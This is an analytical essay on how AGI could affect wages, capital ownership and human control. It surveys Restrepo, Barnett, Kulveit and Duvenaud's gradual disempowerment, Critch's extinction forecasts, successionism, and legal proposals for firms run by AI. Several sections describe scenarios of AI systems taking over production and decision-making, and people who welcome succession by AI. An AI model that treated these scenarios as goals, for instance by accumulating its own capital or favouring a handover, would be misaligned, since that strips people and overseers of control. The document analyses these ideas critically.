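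The path to this economy depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate the least demanding tasks first and workers gradually move to others. Total wages rise throughout, although each group's pay falls for a while when machines take over some of its tasks. If AI's abilities are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and pay can jump up or down. Workers whose skills machines still lack earn a premium, which disappears once AI can do all their tasks. Lichtenberg sees an early version of this in data-centre construction, where workers earn about 81,800 dollars a year, roughly 32% more than on other building projects. A building boom would raise their pay anyway, but Restrepo's analysis implies that the premium will disappear once machines can do the work.

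AI that can do research would speed up growth further. In standard growth models, the long-run pace of discovery depends on population, because only people do research. In Restrepo's model, it comes to depend on compute instead. Output then grows (1 + 1/*β*) times as fast as compute, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and *β* is 2, output grows by 15% a year. Explosive growth in output would require explosive growth in the supply of compute.

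### How far away this economy is

Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, though elsewhere in the paper he gives the lower figure as 10¹⁵. With the first range, 8 billion brains perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second. He puts the world's computers at 10²¹, so people have at least 80,000 times as much computing power. His long-run figure is 10⁵⁴, based on estimates of future computing by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Even if compute doubled every two years, it would take about two centuries to reach that figure.

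The labour share in Restrepo's AGI economy cannot exceed human compute divided by the sum of human and machine compute. The table shows this upper limit for different amounts of machine compute.

| Machine compute, operations per second | Highest labour share at 10¹⁶ per brain | Highest labour share at 10¹⁸ per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10²⁶ | 44% | 99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 44% |
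| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 10⁵⁴ | practically zero | practically zero |

Compute has grown since the estimate Restrepo used. The research group Epoch AI put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s on 31 March 2026, in *Largest AI Data Center*. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares other chips with it by how many low-precision, 8-bit operations they can perform. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second, so the total is about 4 × 10²² a second. That is 40 times Restrepo's figure, though the two estimates may not count the same kinds of operation. It still matches only 40,000 to 4 million human brains.

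The gap could close quickly if growth continued at its recent pace, but on current spending figures that pace cannot last for 8 years. Compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, machines would match 8 billion brains in about 8 years on the lower estimate and 13 on the higher one. Capacity would have to grow about 2,000-fold in those 8 years. Even if chips became 40% better value each year, annual spending would have to rise about 140-fold. Spending on computing infrastructure was already 1.4% of US national income in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

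Thompson and colleagues make a related objection, that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing even though the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Chips designed for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues add that better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Some of their evidence that automation will be slow is already out of date. They cite the best AI score at the time on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which was 16%, but later systems have scored far higher.

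Better algorithms also make the brain a poor measure of how much compute a worker's job requires. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. Agents can work 168 hours a week, so 33 to 171 million of them would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours a week. Those agents could not do every job, but on these estimates compute may become plentiful for office work much sooner than the comparison with brains implies.

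The same uncertainty affects the limit on wages. If an hour on an H100 chip costs 2 dollars, replicating a person costs 10 dollars an hour if it takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, and 1,000 dollars an hour if it takes 10¹⁸. More efficient algorithms would lower both costs, and therefore the most an employer would pay.

### Paying for the machines

Firms have to pay for all this compute, and some of the money they invest comes from workers' savings. Automation that reduces wages also reduces those savings, so it could reduce its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when automation no longer needs workers' savings. They call this point breakaway, and it comes when the savings of those who own ordinary capital and AI cover the cost of both maintaining the machines and automating further.

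Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 50, owners of ordinary capital 30 and owners of AI 20. Both groups of owners save 30% of their income, workers save 10%, and continued automation costs 18 a year. The owners together save only 15, so automation depends on some of the 5 that workers save. Suppose firms then automate more tasks using machines that are worse than the workers they replace. Output falls to 95, wages fall to 33.25, and the owners' combined income rises from 50 to 61.75. The owners now save about 18.5, so they can pay for automation themselves.

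Breakaway can therefore happen while the economy is shrinking and people still do many of its tasks. It may not last, because the remaining tasks may cost more to automate. If the yearly cost in the example rose to 19, the owners would need workers' savings again. The condition also covers only finance, and firms would still need buyers for what they make.

In Edhan and Hellman's model, breakaway does not determine what happens to workers' income. Adding more AI lowers total pay if AI is a close substitute for people and raises total pay otherwise. Even when machines do nearly everything, workers may earn a substantial amount if AI makes them productive enough in their remaining tasks.

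A job needs a person until machines can do all its essential tasks, so the number of jobs at first falls more slowly than the number of tasks left to people. If every job had 18 essential tasks and tasks were automated at random, 85% of jobs would still need a person once machines did 90% of tasks. At 99%, about 17% of jobs would still need one, and at 99.9%, fewer than 2%. On these assumptions, most job losses come after machines do 90% of tasks.

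### Whether wages would rise or fall

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more in an AGI economy than they did before any automation by AI, because they could always go back to working without it. If ten people left the meal economy to farm and cook for themselves, they would make 5 meals, while the economy they left would lose 8. A competitive economy already gets the most it can from its resources, so leaving cannot raise total output. Workers' total pay must therefore be at least as high as what they could produce on their own, though some groups could still earn less.

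The argument works only if the people who leave can take everything they need with them. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, because those people would then have to compete with the AGI economy for these resources. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects this kind of scarcity. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

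Barnett uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land. In this formula, AGI has the same effect as an enormous increase in the number of workers. The table applies the formula to an economy where 60% of income goes to labour, 30% to owners of capital such as factories and railways, and 10% to landowners.

| Change | Wage, if it was 100 at the start |
|---|---|
| Labour grows 10-fold | 40 |
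| Labour and capital grow 10-fold | 79 |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold | 50 |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold, and productivity doubles | 100 |

Barnett's main short-run worry is that the number of AI workers could outgrow the physical capital they need, since compute doubles every few years but doubling the US railway network would take far longer. But AGI could also speed up construction and invention, so he thinks wages might hold steady or rise for many years.

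In the long run, he expects land and energy to become the constraint. He argues that technology cannot improve forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, extra AI workers would push wages down. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. AI workers could keep the economy running at wages too low to feed a person, and might also use the land people need to grow food.

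The two economists disagree about whether everything that production needs can grow along with AI. If it can, as in Restrepo's main model, extra compute does not reduce what a worker adds to output, but it does if land or equipment cannot keep up. Philip Trammell, an economist who has also written about wages after full automation, reaches the same conclusion by comparing several models. He thinks constant returns to scale are a reasonable approximation for now, because only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources.

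That approximation is weakest in the distant future that Restrepo describes. In the formula behind the table, a 1,000-fold expansion halves wages, and doubling productivity offsets the loss. A 10²⁰-fold expansion would cut wages to a hundredth unless productivity rose 100-fold. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help to increase the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and income from land together would still rise.

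The table's economy shows how little that may help workers. Suppose it pays 60 in wages and 10 to landowners at the start. After the 1,000-fold expansion, with no gain in productivity, human workers receive 30 and landowners about 5,000. People as a whole are richer, but workers who own no land have lost half their income.

Trammell describes another way wages could fall, one that does not depend on scarce land. Some capital, such as an electrician's van, makes workers more productive, and some works without them. If machines that work alone improve faster than workers' tools, investors will move their money into those machines and leave workers with fewer tools. But he rejects the common argument that nobody will pay a person much when a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour could produce something that valuable, power companies could charge a high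 price for the electricity.

Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo starts from an economy without any compute, so his result does not show that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They also doubt that pay would continue to reflect what workers add to output. If the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules that determine how income is shared.

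### Workers and horses

In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as farm horses had when tractors arrived. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. The animals were as strong as ever, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Barnett expects something similar to happen to human wages.

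Acemoglu and Restrepo replied in 2018 that displaced workers will find new tasks because people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex work. A farmhand, for example, could become a tractor mechanic. Restrepo's later model assumes that AGI can do the new tasks as well, so this argument no longer holds there. People keep a weaker advantage in that model, because their work saves compute. A horse also saves the fuel that a tractor would burn, but a farmer will keep it for that reason only if the fuel costs more than the horse's feed.

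Unlike horses, people can also own machines and vote. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that wages may collapse but expect most people to become much richer through investments and government payments. They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous state benefits. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than 150,000 dollars a year. Their company builds technology to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this forecast. They concede that people who own almost nothing could be left out, but consider the risk small in rich democracies.

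Qatari citizens receive this income because their state controls the country's wealth and reserves most benefits for them. People in an AGI economy would need a similar claim on compute. Five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income out of the gains, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Workers have often won such concessions by threatening to strike. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

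## The view that competition will pass control to machines

The idea that competition will pass control of production to machines is much older than AI. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made an early version of the argument in 1863 in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper that appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Half in jest, he applied Darwin's new theory to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors.

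Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat them well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Machines would lose this need if they became able to reproduce, which Butler thought might happen because "man's interest lies in that direction". He urged people to destroy every machine, and said that if this was no longer possible, human servitude had already begun.

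In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), an imaginary country has destroyed most of its machines because of a treatise on the danger they posed. The treatise argues that machines gain ground by serving people's material interests. Machines cannot struggle for survival themselves, but people competing with one another do it for them, because they prosper by improving machinery and fall behind if they neglect it.

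He also put the opposite case in an 1865 article, describing machines as extra limbs that people add to their bodies. On that view, the important division is between the rich, who can command railways and steamships, and the poor, who cannot. People who expect owners and governments to keep control of machines reason similarly today.

### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their co-authors published a modern version of the argument in 2025. They call the process gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as these stop needing them, without any sudden takeover. In the version they presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people. A firm has to pay enough to attract workers and make things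 that customers want. A government needs people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff its offices. Songs, stories and beliefs spread only if people like them enough to pass them on.

Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to compete with people in almost all these roles, including making decisions, producing art and keeping others company. They predict that managers and officials will come under pressure to involve people less, and that those who resist will lose business or influence to those who do not. Once an institution can grow without people, its growth no longer depends on whether people are doing well. Restrepo drew a similar conclusion about economic growth, and Kulveit and his co-authors extend it to governments and culture.

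The argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks, because users have reasons to hand over more control. It doesn't require the systems to cooperate with each other or to want power.

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, explained the political side of this view in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A government that no longer needs workers or soldiers loses that reason to respect their freedom.

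Duvenaud thinks states would also gain a reason to restrict protest. Most people today cannot spend all day blocking roads, because they have jobs. If 30% or 40% of them had nothing else to do, he expects that no state could tolerate protest on that scale. States that cracked down would then have an advantage over those that did not.

History supports only part of this. Rulers always needed peasants and soldiers, yet for most of history ordinary people had almost no say in government, so being needed was not enough to win them political rights. Duvenaud's account depends on the narrower claim that industrial economies needed people who were educated and free to move about. If political freedom also had other causes, such as beliefs about rights or organised campaigns for the vote, some of it could outlast the need for workers.

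### Four incentives to replace people

Kulveit and his co-authors describe four incentives that would lead firms and others to use AI in place of people. The most familiar is what they call competitive pressure. If a firm's rivals let AI set prices and order stock, the firm may lose customers by waiting for a person to approve each decision. The strength of this pressure depends on the market, and economists have modelled it for competing firms.

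*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant before they compete with AI alone. Such a team may win because it works faster, even if the person in it no longer uses much judgement and the team's work has stopped reflecting the values that people working alone would bring to it. This change would not appear in employment figures, because a person would still hold the job.

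AI is also easier to scale than human labour. Training each doctor takes more than a decade, whereas a company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as its compute allows. An employer who wants to expand quickly may therefore choose AI even where a person would do the work as well at the same price.

Kulveit and his co-authors use the term "governance gaps" for differences in how the law treats people and machines. Employers have to obey minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. Suppose a worker costs a firm 45,000 a year, including 6,000 in social security contributions. A machine that costs 42,000 a year saves the firm 3,000, although the worker would cost only 39,000 without the contributions. Governments could remove this advantage by taxing both alike, so it is the easiest of the four incentives to change.

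The remaining incentive is anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to overtake human skills, students may not train for long, employers may not teach beginners and governments may spend less on universities. Skilled people then become scarcer, which gives firms another reason to use AI. So the expectation can help bring about the result, even if AI would otherwise have taken much longer to catch up. Duvenaud predicts that investors will stop funding education because fully automated alternatives will pay better.

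### Living well without influence

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live better than they do now but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In the absolute case, they can no longer obtain necessities such as food, housing and energy. In this illustration, firms use all the income that people do not receive to build more machines.

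| Stage | Output of the economy | People's income | People's share | Cost of their food, housing and energy | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100% | 30 | 70 |
| Relative disempowerment | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 150 | 150 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 360 | −60 |

People's income and share are the same in the last two rows, but in the last row competition for land and energy has made necessities twelve times as expensive as at the start, rather than five times. Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence rests on the same kind of scarcity.

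Duvenaud expects a comfortable period first, perhaps a long one, in which people have cheap goods, good services and luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. Trouble would begin when land or power became scarce again. He imagines a family living on an acre that could instead support millions of digital minds, and a government that comes to see the family's way of life as "criminally decadent". This is a moral judgement, and a government could refuse to make it however high the price of land.

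*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Whether they could regain it matters more than how comfortable they are. People could lose this influence while keeping formal authority. Voters might still elect a parliament, for instance, but if its laws could no longer change what machine-run firms did, the voters would have lost the practical ability to stop or redirect the machines.

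Duvenaud compares people in that position to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He also mentions kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads. These cases show that people can keep titles and property and still lose control. But control passed to other people, many of whom wanted it, so the cases are weaker evidence that it could pass to machines that want nothing. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small income from the machine economy forever. Those who expect owners to keep control base much of their case on that possibility.

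### Industries that stop needing people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expects a similar process, which he calls industrial dehumanization, to end in human extinction. Automated industries would supply one another until they could keep going without people as producers or customers. For example, mines could supply metal to robot factories, the robots could build power stations, and the power stations could run data centres that manage the mines. Whether machines could do all this work is a separate, technical question.

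Critch thinks people would then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. Industries that employ and feed people have a commercial reason to keep water clean and farmland productive, which machine-run industries that sell only to other machines lack.

Machine-run firms would still have owners, and owners usually want to spend some of their profits. Suppose two firms each earn 20% a year on their capital. One pays half its profits to shareholders, who spend the money on food and houses, so the firm grows by 10% a year. The other reinvests everything and grows by 20%. If they start at the same size, the second firm is about nine times as large as the first after 25 years, and nearly 80 times as large after 50. Duvenaud argues more generally that competition selects for growth for its own sake.

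But the second firm's owners have to keep turning down the income. If they began to spend their profits after 50 years, part of the economy would go back to making things for people, or at least for those owners. Competition can reward firms that neglect human wants, but it cannot by itself stop their owners from changing their minds. Critch's account therefore depends on owners who do not object or who can no longer give orders that the firm will follow.

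In 2024, Critch estimated an 85% chance of human extinction by 2050. He saw a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that led to extinction. He saw a further 50% chance that people would avoid this but gradually cede control to AI afterwards, and die out as a result. By these estimates, extinction would still be about 77% likely (50 out of 65) if people survived the arrival of AGI. He thought most of the risk of ceding control fell between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

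These are personal forecasts. Critch gave reasons for them but no calculation, and he cited more than ten years of private forecasting practice, which others cannot check. Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but by "doom" he means the destruction of much of what humanity values. Some people could survive that outcome, so the two figures do not confirm each other.

One reader doubted that machine industries could cause extinction within a decade if people had solved the problem of controlling AI. Critch largely agreed about the next decade, but replied that his forecast also covered extinctions completed as late as 2050. He had already argued that obedient AI systems could still serve creators or users who did not care whether humanity survived.

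### People who accept being replaced

Critch uses the word "successionism" for the attitude of people who foresee that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes and accept it. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy that excludes human beings, and to gain power by doing so until machines replace them too. He also thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. This is his impression from talking to hundreds of colleagues, who are not a random sample of AI developers.

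Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method of training AI by reward, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AI systems inherit human culture and so count as descendants in the general theory of evolution, even without human DNA. He thinks people should treat them with the indulgence that living things usually show their offspring. Butler also applied Darwin's theory to machines, but he proposed in his letter to destroy them, while Hanson welcomes them as successors.

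Other statements are harder to interpret. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", comparing humanity to the small program that starts a computer. The philosopher Émile Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace people. A bootloader has no further role once the computer is running, but Musk did not say what should happen to people once superintelligence exists.

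Torres also objects to the term. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), they argue that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still hope to become a new species that takes over from humanity, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. If Torres is right, Critch's definition leaves out some people who might accept an economy that no longer serves ordinary humans.

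In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit tries to explain why successionism might spread. He argues that people who build AI while believing it to be dangerous feel a painful tension, since few want to see themselves as villains. An idea that casts them as heroes on the right side of history and promises a good future relieves this tension, whether or not it is true. Kulveit lists among the ingredients of such ideas the claim by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. His account is plausible but untested, and it could also apply to other beliefs, including the belief that AI will ruin humanity, which gives its holders a heroic role too.

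More people in the industry may accept rule by AI than accept extinction. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to a superintelligent AI ruling humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he preferred it to everybody dying, and he hoped the AI would be benevolent. Teslo writes that many people in San Francisco regard rule by AI as one of the better outcomes, though she had lived there for only three weeks.

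Critics call the plan to let AI take charge "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak both reject it. Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that the public does not want a handover but have no better plan. He also thinks every alternative is worse than a handover, except not building superintelligent AI. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" attributed the handover to competition. He wrote that organisations, whatever their original purpose, tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI because doing so has predicted success better than anything else.

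### Which steps follow from economic incentives

Profit explains some parts of these two accounts much better than others. For each step, the table lists what firms or owners would gain and, separately, the other conditions the step needs.

| Step | Do firms or owners gain? | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers | Yes, where machines cost less | Machines that can do the work |
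| Firms let machines make decisions | Yes, where machines decide faster or better | Laws that allow it |
| Society spends less on human skills | Often | A belief that AI will soon overtake people |
| Governments stop serving people | Only some of them | Rulers who can ignore voters |
| AI changes what people value | Yes, if they sell AI-made content or companionship | People who adopt the new values |
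| Industries stop supplying people | No, while people have money to spend | Owners who forgo income or lose control of their firms |
| People cannot reverse the change | Some may | A failure to act together in time |

Kulveit and his co-authors connect these steps through feedback between the economy, the state and culture. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Mowshowitz's sympathetic summary of the argument, gives an example. People might try to use government and public opinion to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that profit on influencing both. A government that relied on those companies for revenue would find it harder to refuse them, though how governments behave when they stop depending on taxes from workers is an empirical question.

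Writers disagree about where the process would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would start in culture, because people govern both the economy and the state by the values they learn from culture. On this account, AI-generated culture distorts politics, which weakens the regulation of business and so speeds up the use of AI. Its evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on political opinion and trust in institutions. The size of that effect is disputed, and even a strong effect on opinion would not show that people had lost the power to regulate business.

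In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the account by Kulveit and his co-authors because all the feedback in it reinforces the risk and none slows it down, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely, because people form movements, argue about what a technology means and resist being pushed. He cites the historian Alex Roland's remark that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds, so some could learn from the mistakes of others.

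Jedlička's criticism is strongest against the idea that each step leads automatically to the next. He is less fair in saying that Kulveit and his co-authors ignore how people interpret AI. Anticipatory disinvestment depends on interpretation, as does Jedlička's example of a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Duvenaud also takes opposition into account. He expects voters to elect politicians who promise to protect jobs, but expects competition to leave those politicians with no effective way to keep the promise.

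Jedlička does not claim that conflict would make the future safer. He introduces the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, and thinks the most serious disruption may come from that expectation as well as from the technology itself. A revolt against automation might preserve human control, but it might also bring to power a government that used AI to suppress its opponents, in which case some people would keep control while most lost it.

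The argument depends most on Duvenaud's prediction about politicians, because competition constrains a government only if other countries refuse to make the same rules. A country that taxed or limited AI could lose business to one that did not. If the main AI powers agreed on common limits, none would lose business to the others by keeping them. Duvenaud compares the problem to world wars, which people could see coming and still failed to prevent. The comparison supports the idea that failure is possible, but it does not show how likely it is.

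### Protecting industries that serve people

Critch's remedy is for people to protect industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries lose their customers if people die or become poor, so they have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive and well. Critch wants humanity to act as a special interest group and keep its political influence the way successful industries do, by shaping the rules that govern them. He also wants the industries that serve humans to gain enough from AI in the next few years to keep pace with the machine economy.

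Critch does not think law or technical research could do this alone. He believes products change society more than policy papers do, and argues that ChatGPT did more to make people think about AI than all earlier policy work. He founded a healthcare company, so he has a financial interest in the remedy. He says he would find the work worthwhile even if it did not save humanity, because it helps patients.

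People would find it difficult to keep pace. Suppose industries that serve people make up 95% of the economy and grow by 3% a year, while industries that serve only machines make up 5% and grow by 20%. The human share falls to about 29% after 25 years and 4% after 40, although the industries that serve people have more than tripled in size by then. Protecting these industries from decline would not be enough to preserve people's influence. People would also have to use that influence early to limit the growth of the other industries or claim part of the proceeds.

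Critics raised a more basic objection, that humanity could not keep favourable laws without the economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch agreed, and answered that people must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. He said they still have some in healthcare because they are its final customers. His remedy is meant to preserve power that people already have, and would come too late once they had lost it. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of success.

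Another critic doubted that political will would be lacking, because people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. The critic thought it would be harder to get them to agree that the danger is real and that a particular policy would reduce it, but that AI might help with both.

Both replies depend on people's preferences still counting after they stop working. A patient influences a hospital by paying for treatment, or by voting for a government that pays. The remedy can therefore work only if people without jobs still have an income, or votes that governments cannot ignore.

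## The view that owners and governments will keep control

People without jobs could still have an income if they owned the machines, or if they elected governments that taxed the owners. Some economists and AI researchers expect ownership and taxation to keep humans in charge, even if machines do most of the work and make most business decisions. They argue that people would still receive the profits and could decide how to use them, although several expect the profits to go to only a few people.

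### The argument from ownership

Tom Davidson, who has modelled how AI might speed up its own development, makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

A robot that replaces a worker earns no wage, so the money saved goes to the robot's owner as profit or to customers through lower prices. Davidson concludes that if AI systems earn no wages, "all income will be capital income that goes to humans". Even if they could earn wages, he thinks firms might add AI workers so quickly that their pay would fall to the cost of running them. If their pay stayed higher, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give the money to people.

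Davidson also separates making decisions from owning the profits. Competition may push a firm to let AI make its decisions, but it gives the firm no reason to let the AI keep the profits. He writes that he could compete by "letting my AIs make me as much money as possible" without checking anything they did. An owner unhappy with the results could switch to another AI manager, much as shareholders can replace a chief executive.

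Owners also spend some of their income, which gives production a purpose. A mine may sell all its metal to robot factories, but the chain of sales ends with somebody who wants a house or a meal. Davidson applies this to culture too, arguing that even if AI produces most songs and films, people with money will choose which ones succeed. The argument is less convincing here, because songs and films shape what people want, so whoever produces them influences the choice.

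Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies could lose power to AI that does what they want. He counts only dozens of such people, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. If the same sides keep meeting, each can punish the other's cheating later, so cooperation can last. It may still break down if one side expects to win outright within a few years and so has little to fear from later punishment.

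### How reinvestment could move ownership to machines

Davidson's argument covers firms that belong to people. Suppose instead that some machine-run firms belong to nobody and hold 1% of all capital, while human owners hold the other 99%. All capital earns 10% a year. The machine-run firms reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 10% a year. Human owners spend 40% of their return and reinvest the rest, so their capital grows by 6% a year.

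At the start, the machine-run firms have 1/99 as much capital as people do. Each year that ratio rises by a factor of 1.10/1.06, or about 1.038. The firms hold half of all capital when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.06), or about 124 years. If capital earns 30% a year, the growth rates are 30% and 18%, and it takes about 47 years.

| Years from the start | Machine-run firms' share, 10% return | Machine-run firms' share, 30% return |
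|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 6% | 56% |
| 100 | 29% | 99% |
| 150 | 72% | over 99.9% |

At the 10% return, human owners in this example have nearly 1,400 times as much capital after 124 years as they had at the start, but they have still lost half the economy, even though no one took anything from them.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that a shortage of workers limited inequality in the past. When the rich saved more, extra capital became less useful because there were not enough workers to operate it, so returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove that limit, and nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out rich and saved most.

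The example works only if nobody is entitled to take the machine-run firms' profits. If the firms had human shareholders, those shareholders would own all the firms' capital, including reinvested profits, and the machines' share would be zero throughout. A government could also tax the firms' profits at 40%. The firms' capital would then grow no faster than people's, and the machines' share would stay at 1% if people spent the revenue.

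Trammell and Patel suggest requiring everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth. US law already requires charitable foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year. The same rule would cut the machine-run firms' growth to 5% a year when capital earns 10%, so their share of wealth would shrink. If capital earned 30%, they would still grow by 25% a year and would own half of everything after about 80 years. Trammell and Patel therefore consider the 5% minimum close to meaningless in a fast-growing automated economy.

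Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a similar outcome for a whole economy. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In their "dual economy", AI systems respect human property but also build up their own capital, and the human share tends to zero. They suggest that managers might give AI this authority to increase profits and market share. Davidson would reply that managers can let an AI run a firm without letting it own the proceeds. Whether the machine-run firms in the example could exist therefore depends partly on the law.

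### Whether AI systems could own property

In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina and his deregulation minister announced the "non-human corporation", a new kind of company that AI agents or robots could own and run, with human shareholders optional, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Milei also promised to leave AI unregulated and keep corporate tax low. A company with no shareholders and little tax would closely resemble the machine-run firms in the example. The bill still requires a human to be liable for the company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), but that liability does not by itself entitle the person to the profits.

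The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal status would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. He also pointed out that the threat of prison deters human executives but not machines. Milei replied that legal status would make AI-run firms easier to govern, because authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. In a statement from his office, the Presidencia de la Nación, he added that if these firms are riskier, knowing which assets belong to them matters more. Milei is right that a government can tax a registered company more easily than a program trading through hidden accounts. But a government that attracts AI firms by promising low taxes and no regulation has a reason not to use that power.

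Officials in Delaware, the leading US state for company registration, have drafted a bill that would keep a human claim on the profits of companies run by AI. According to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fasken, an "Artificial Intelligence Company" could own property and make contracts without any directors or employees. It would need a member, either a person or another company, to provide its capital and hold a claim to the business similar to a shareholder's, while the AI made the decisions. But if one AI company could be a member of another, several layers of companies might separate the business from any human owner.

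The member would not be liable for the company's debts unless it provided too little capital or used the company to break the law. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY in *‘Not putting brakes on’* that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause. The state's legislators could consider the bill when they return in January 2027. The bill would start with a temporary trial, and officials would choose which companies take part.

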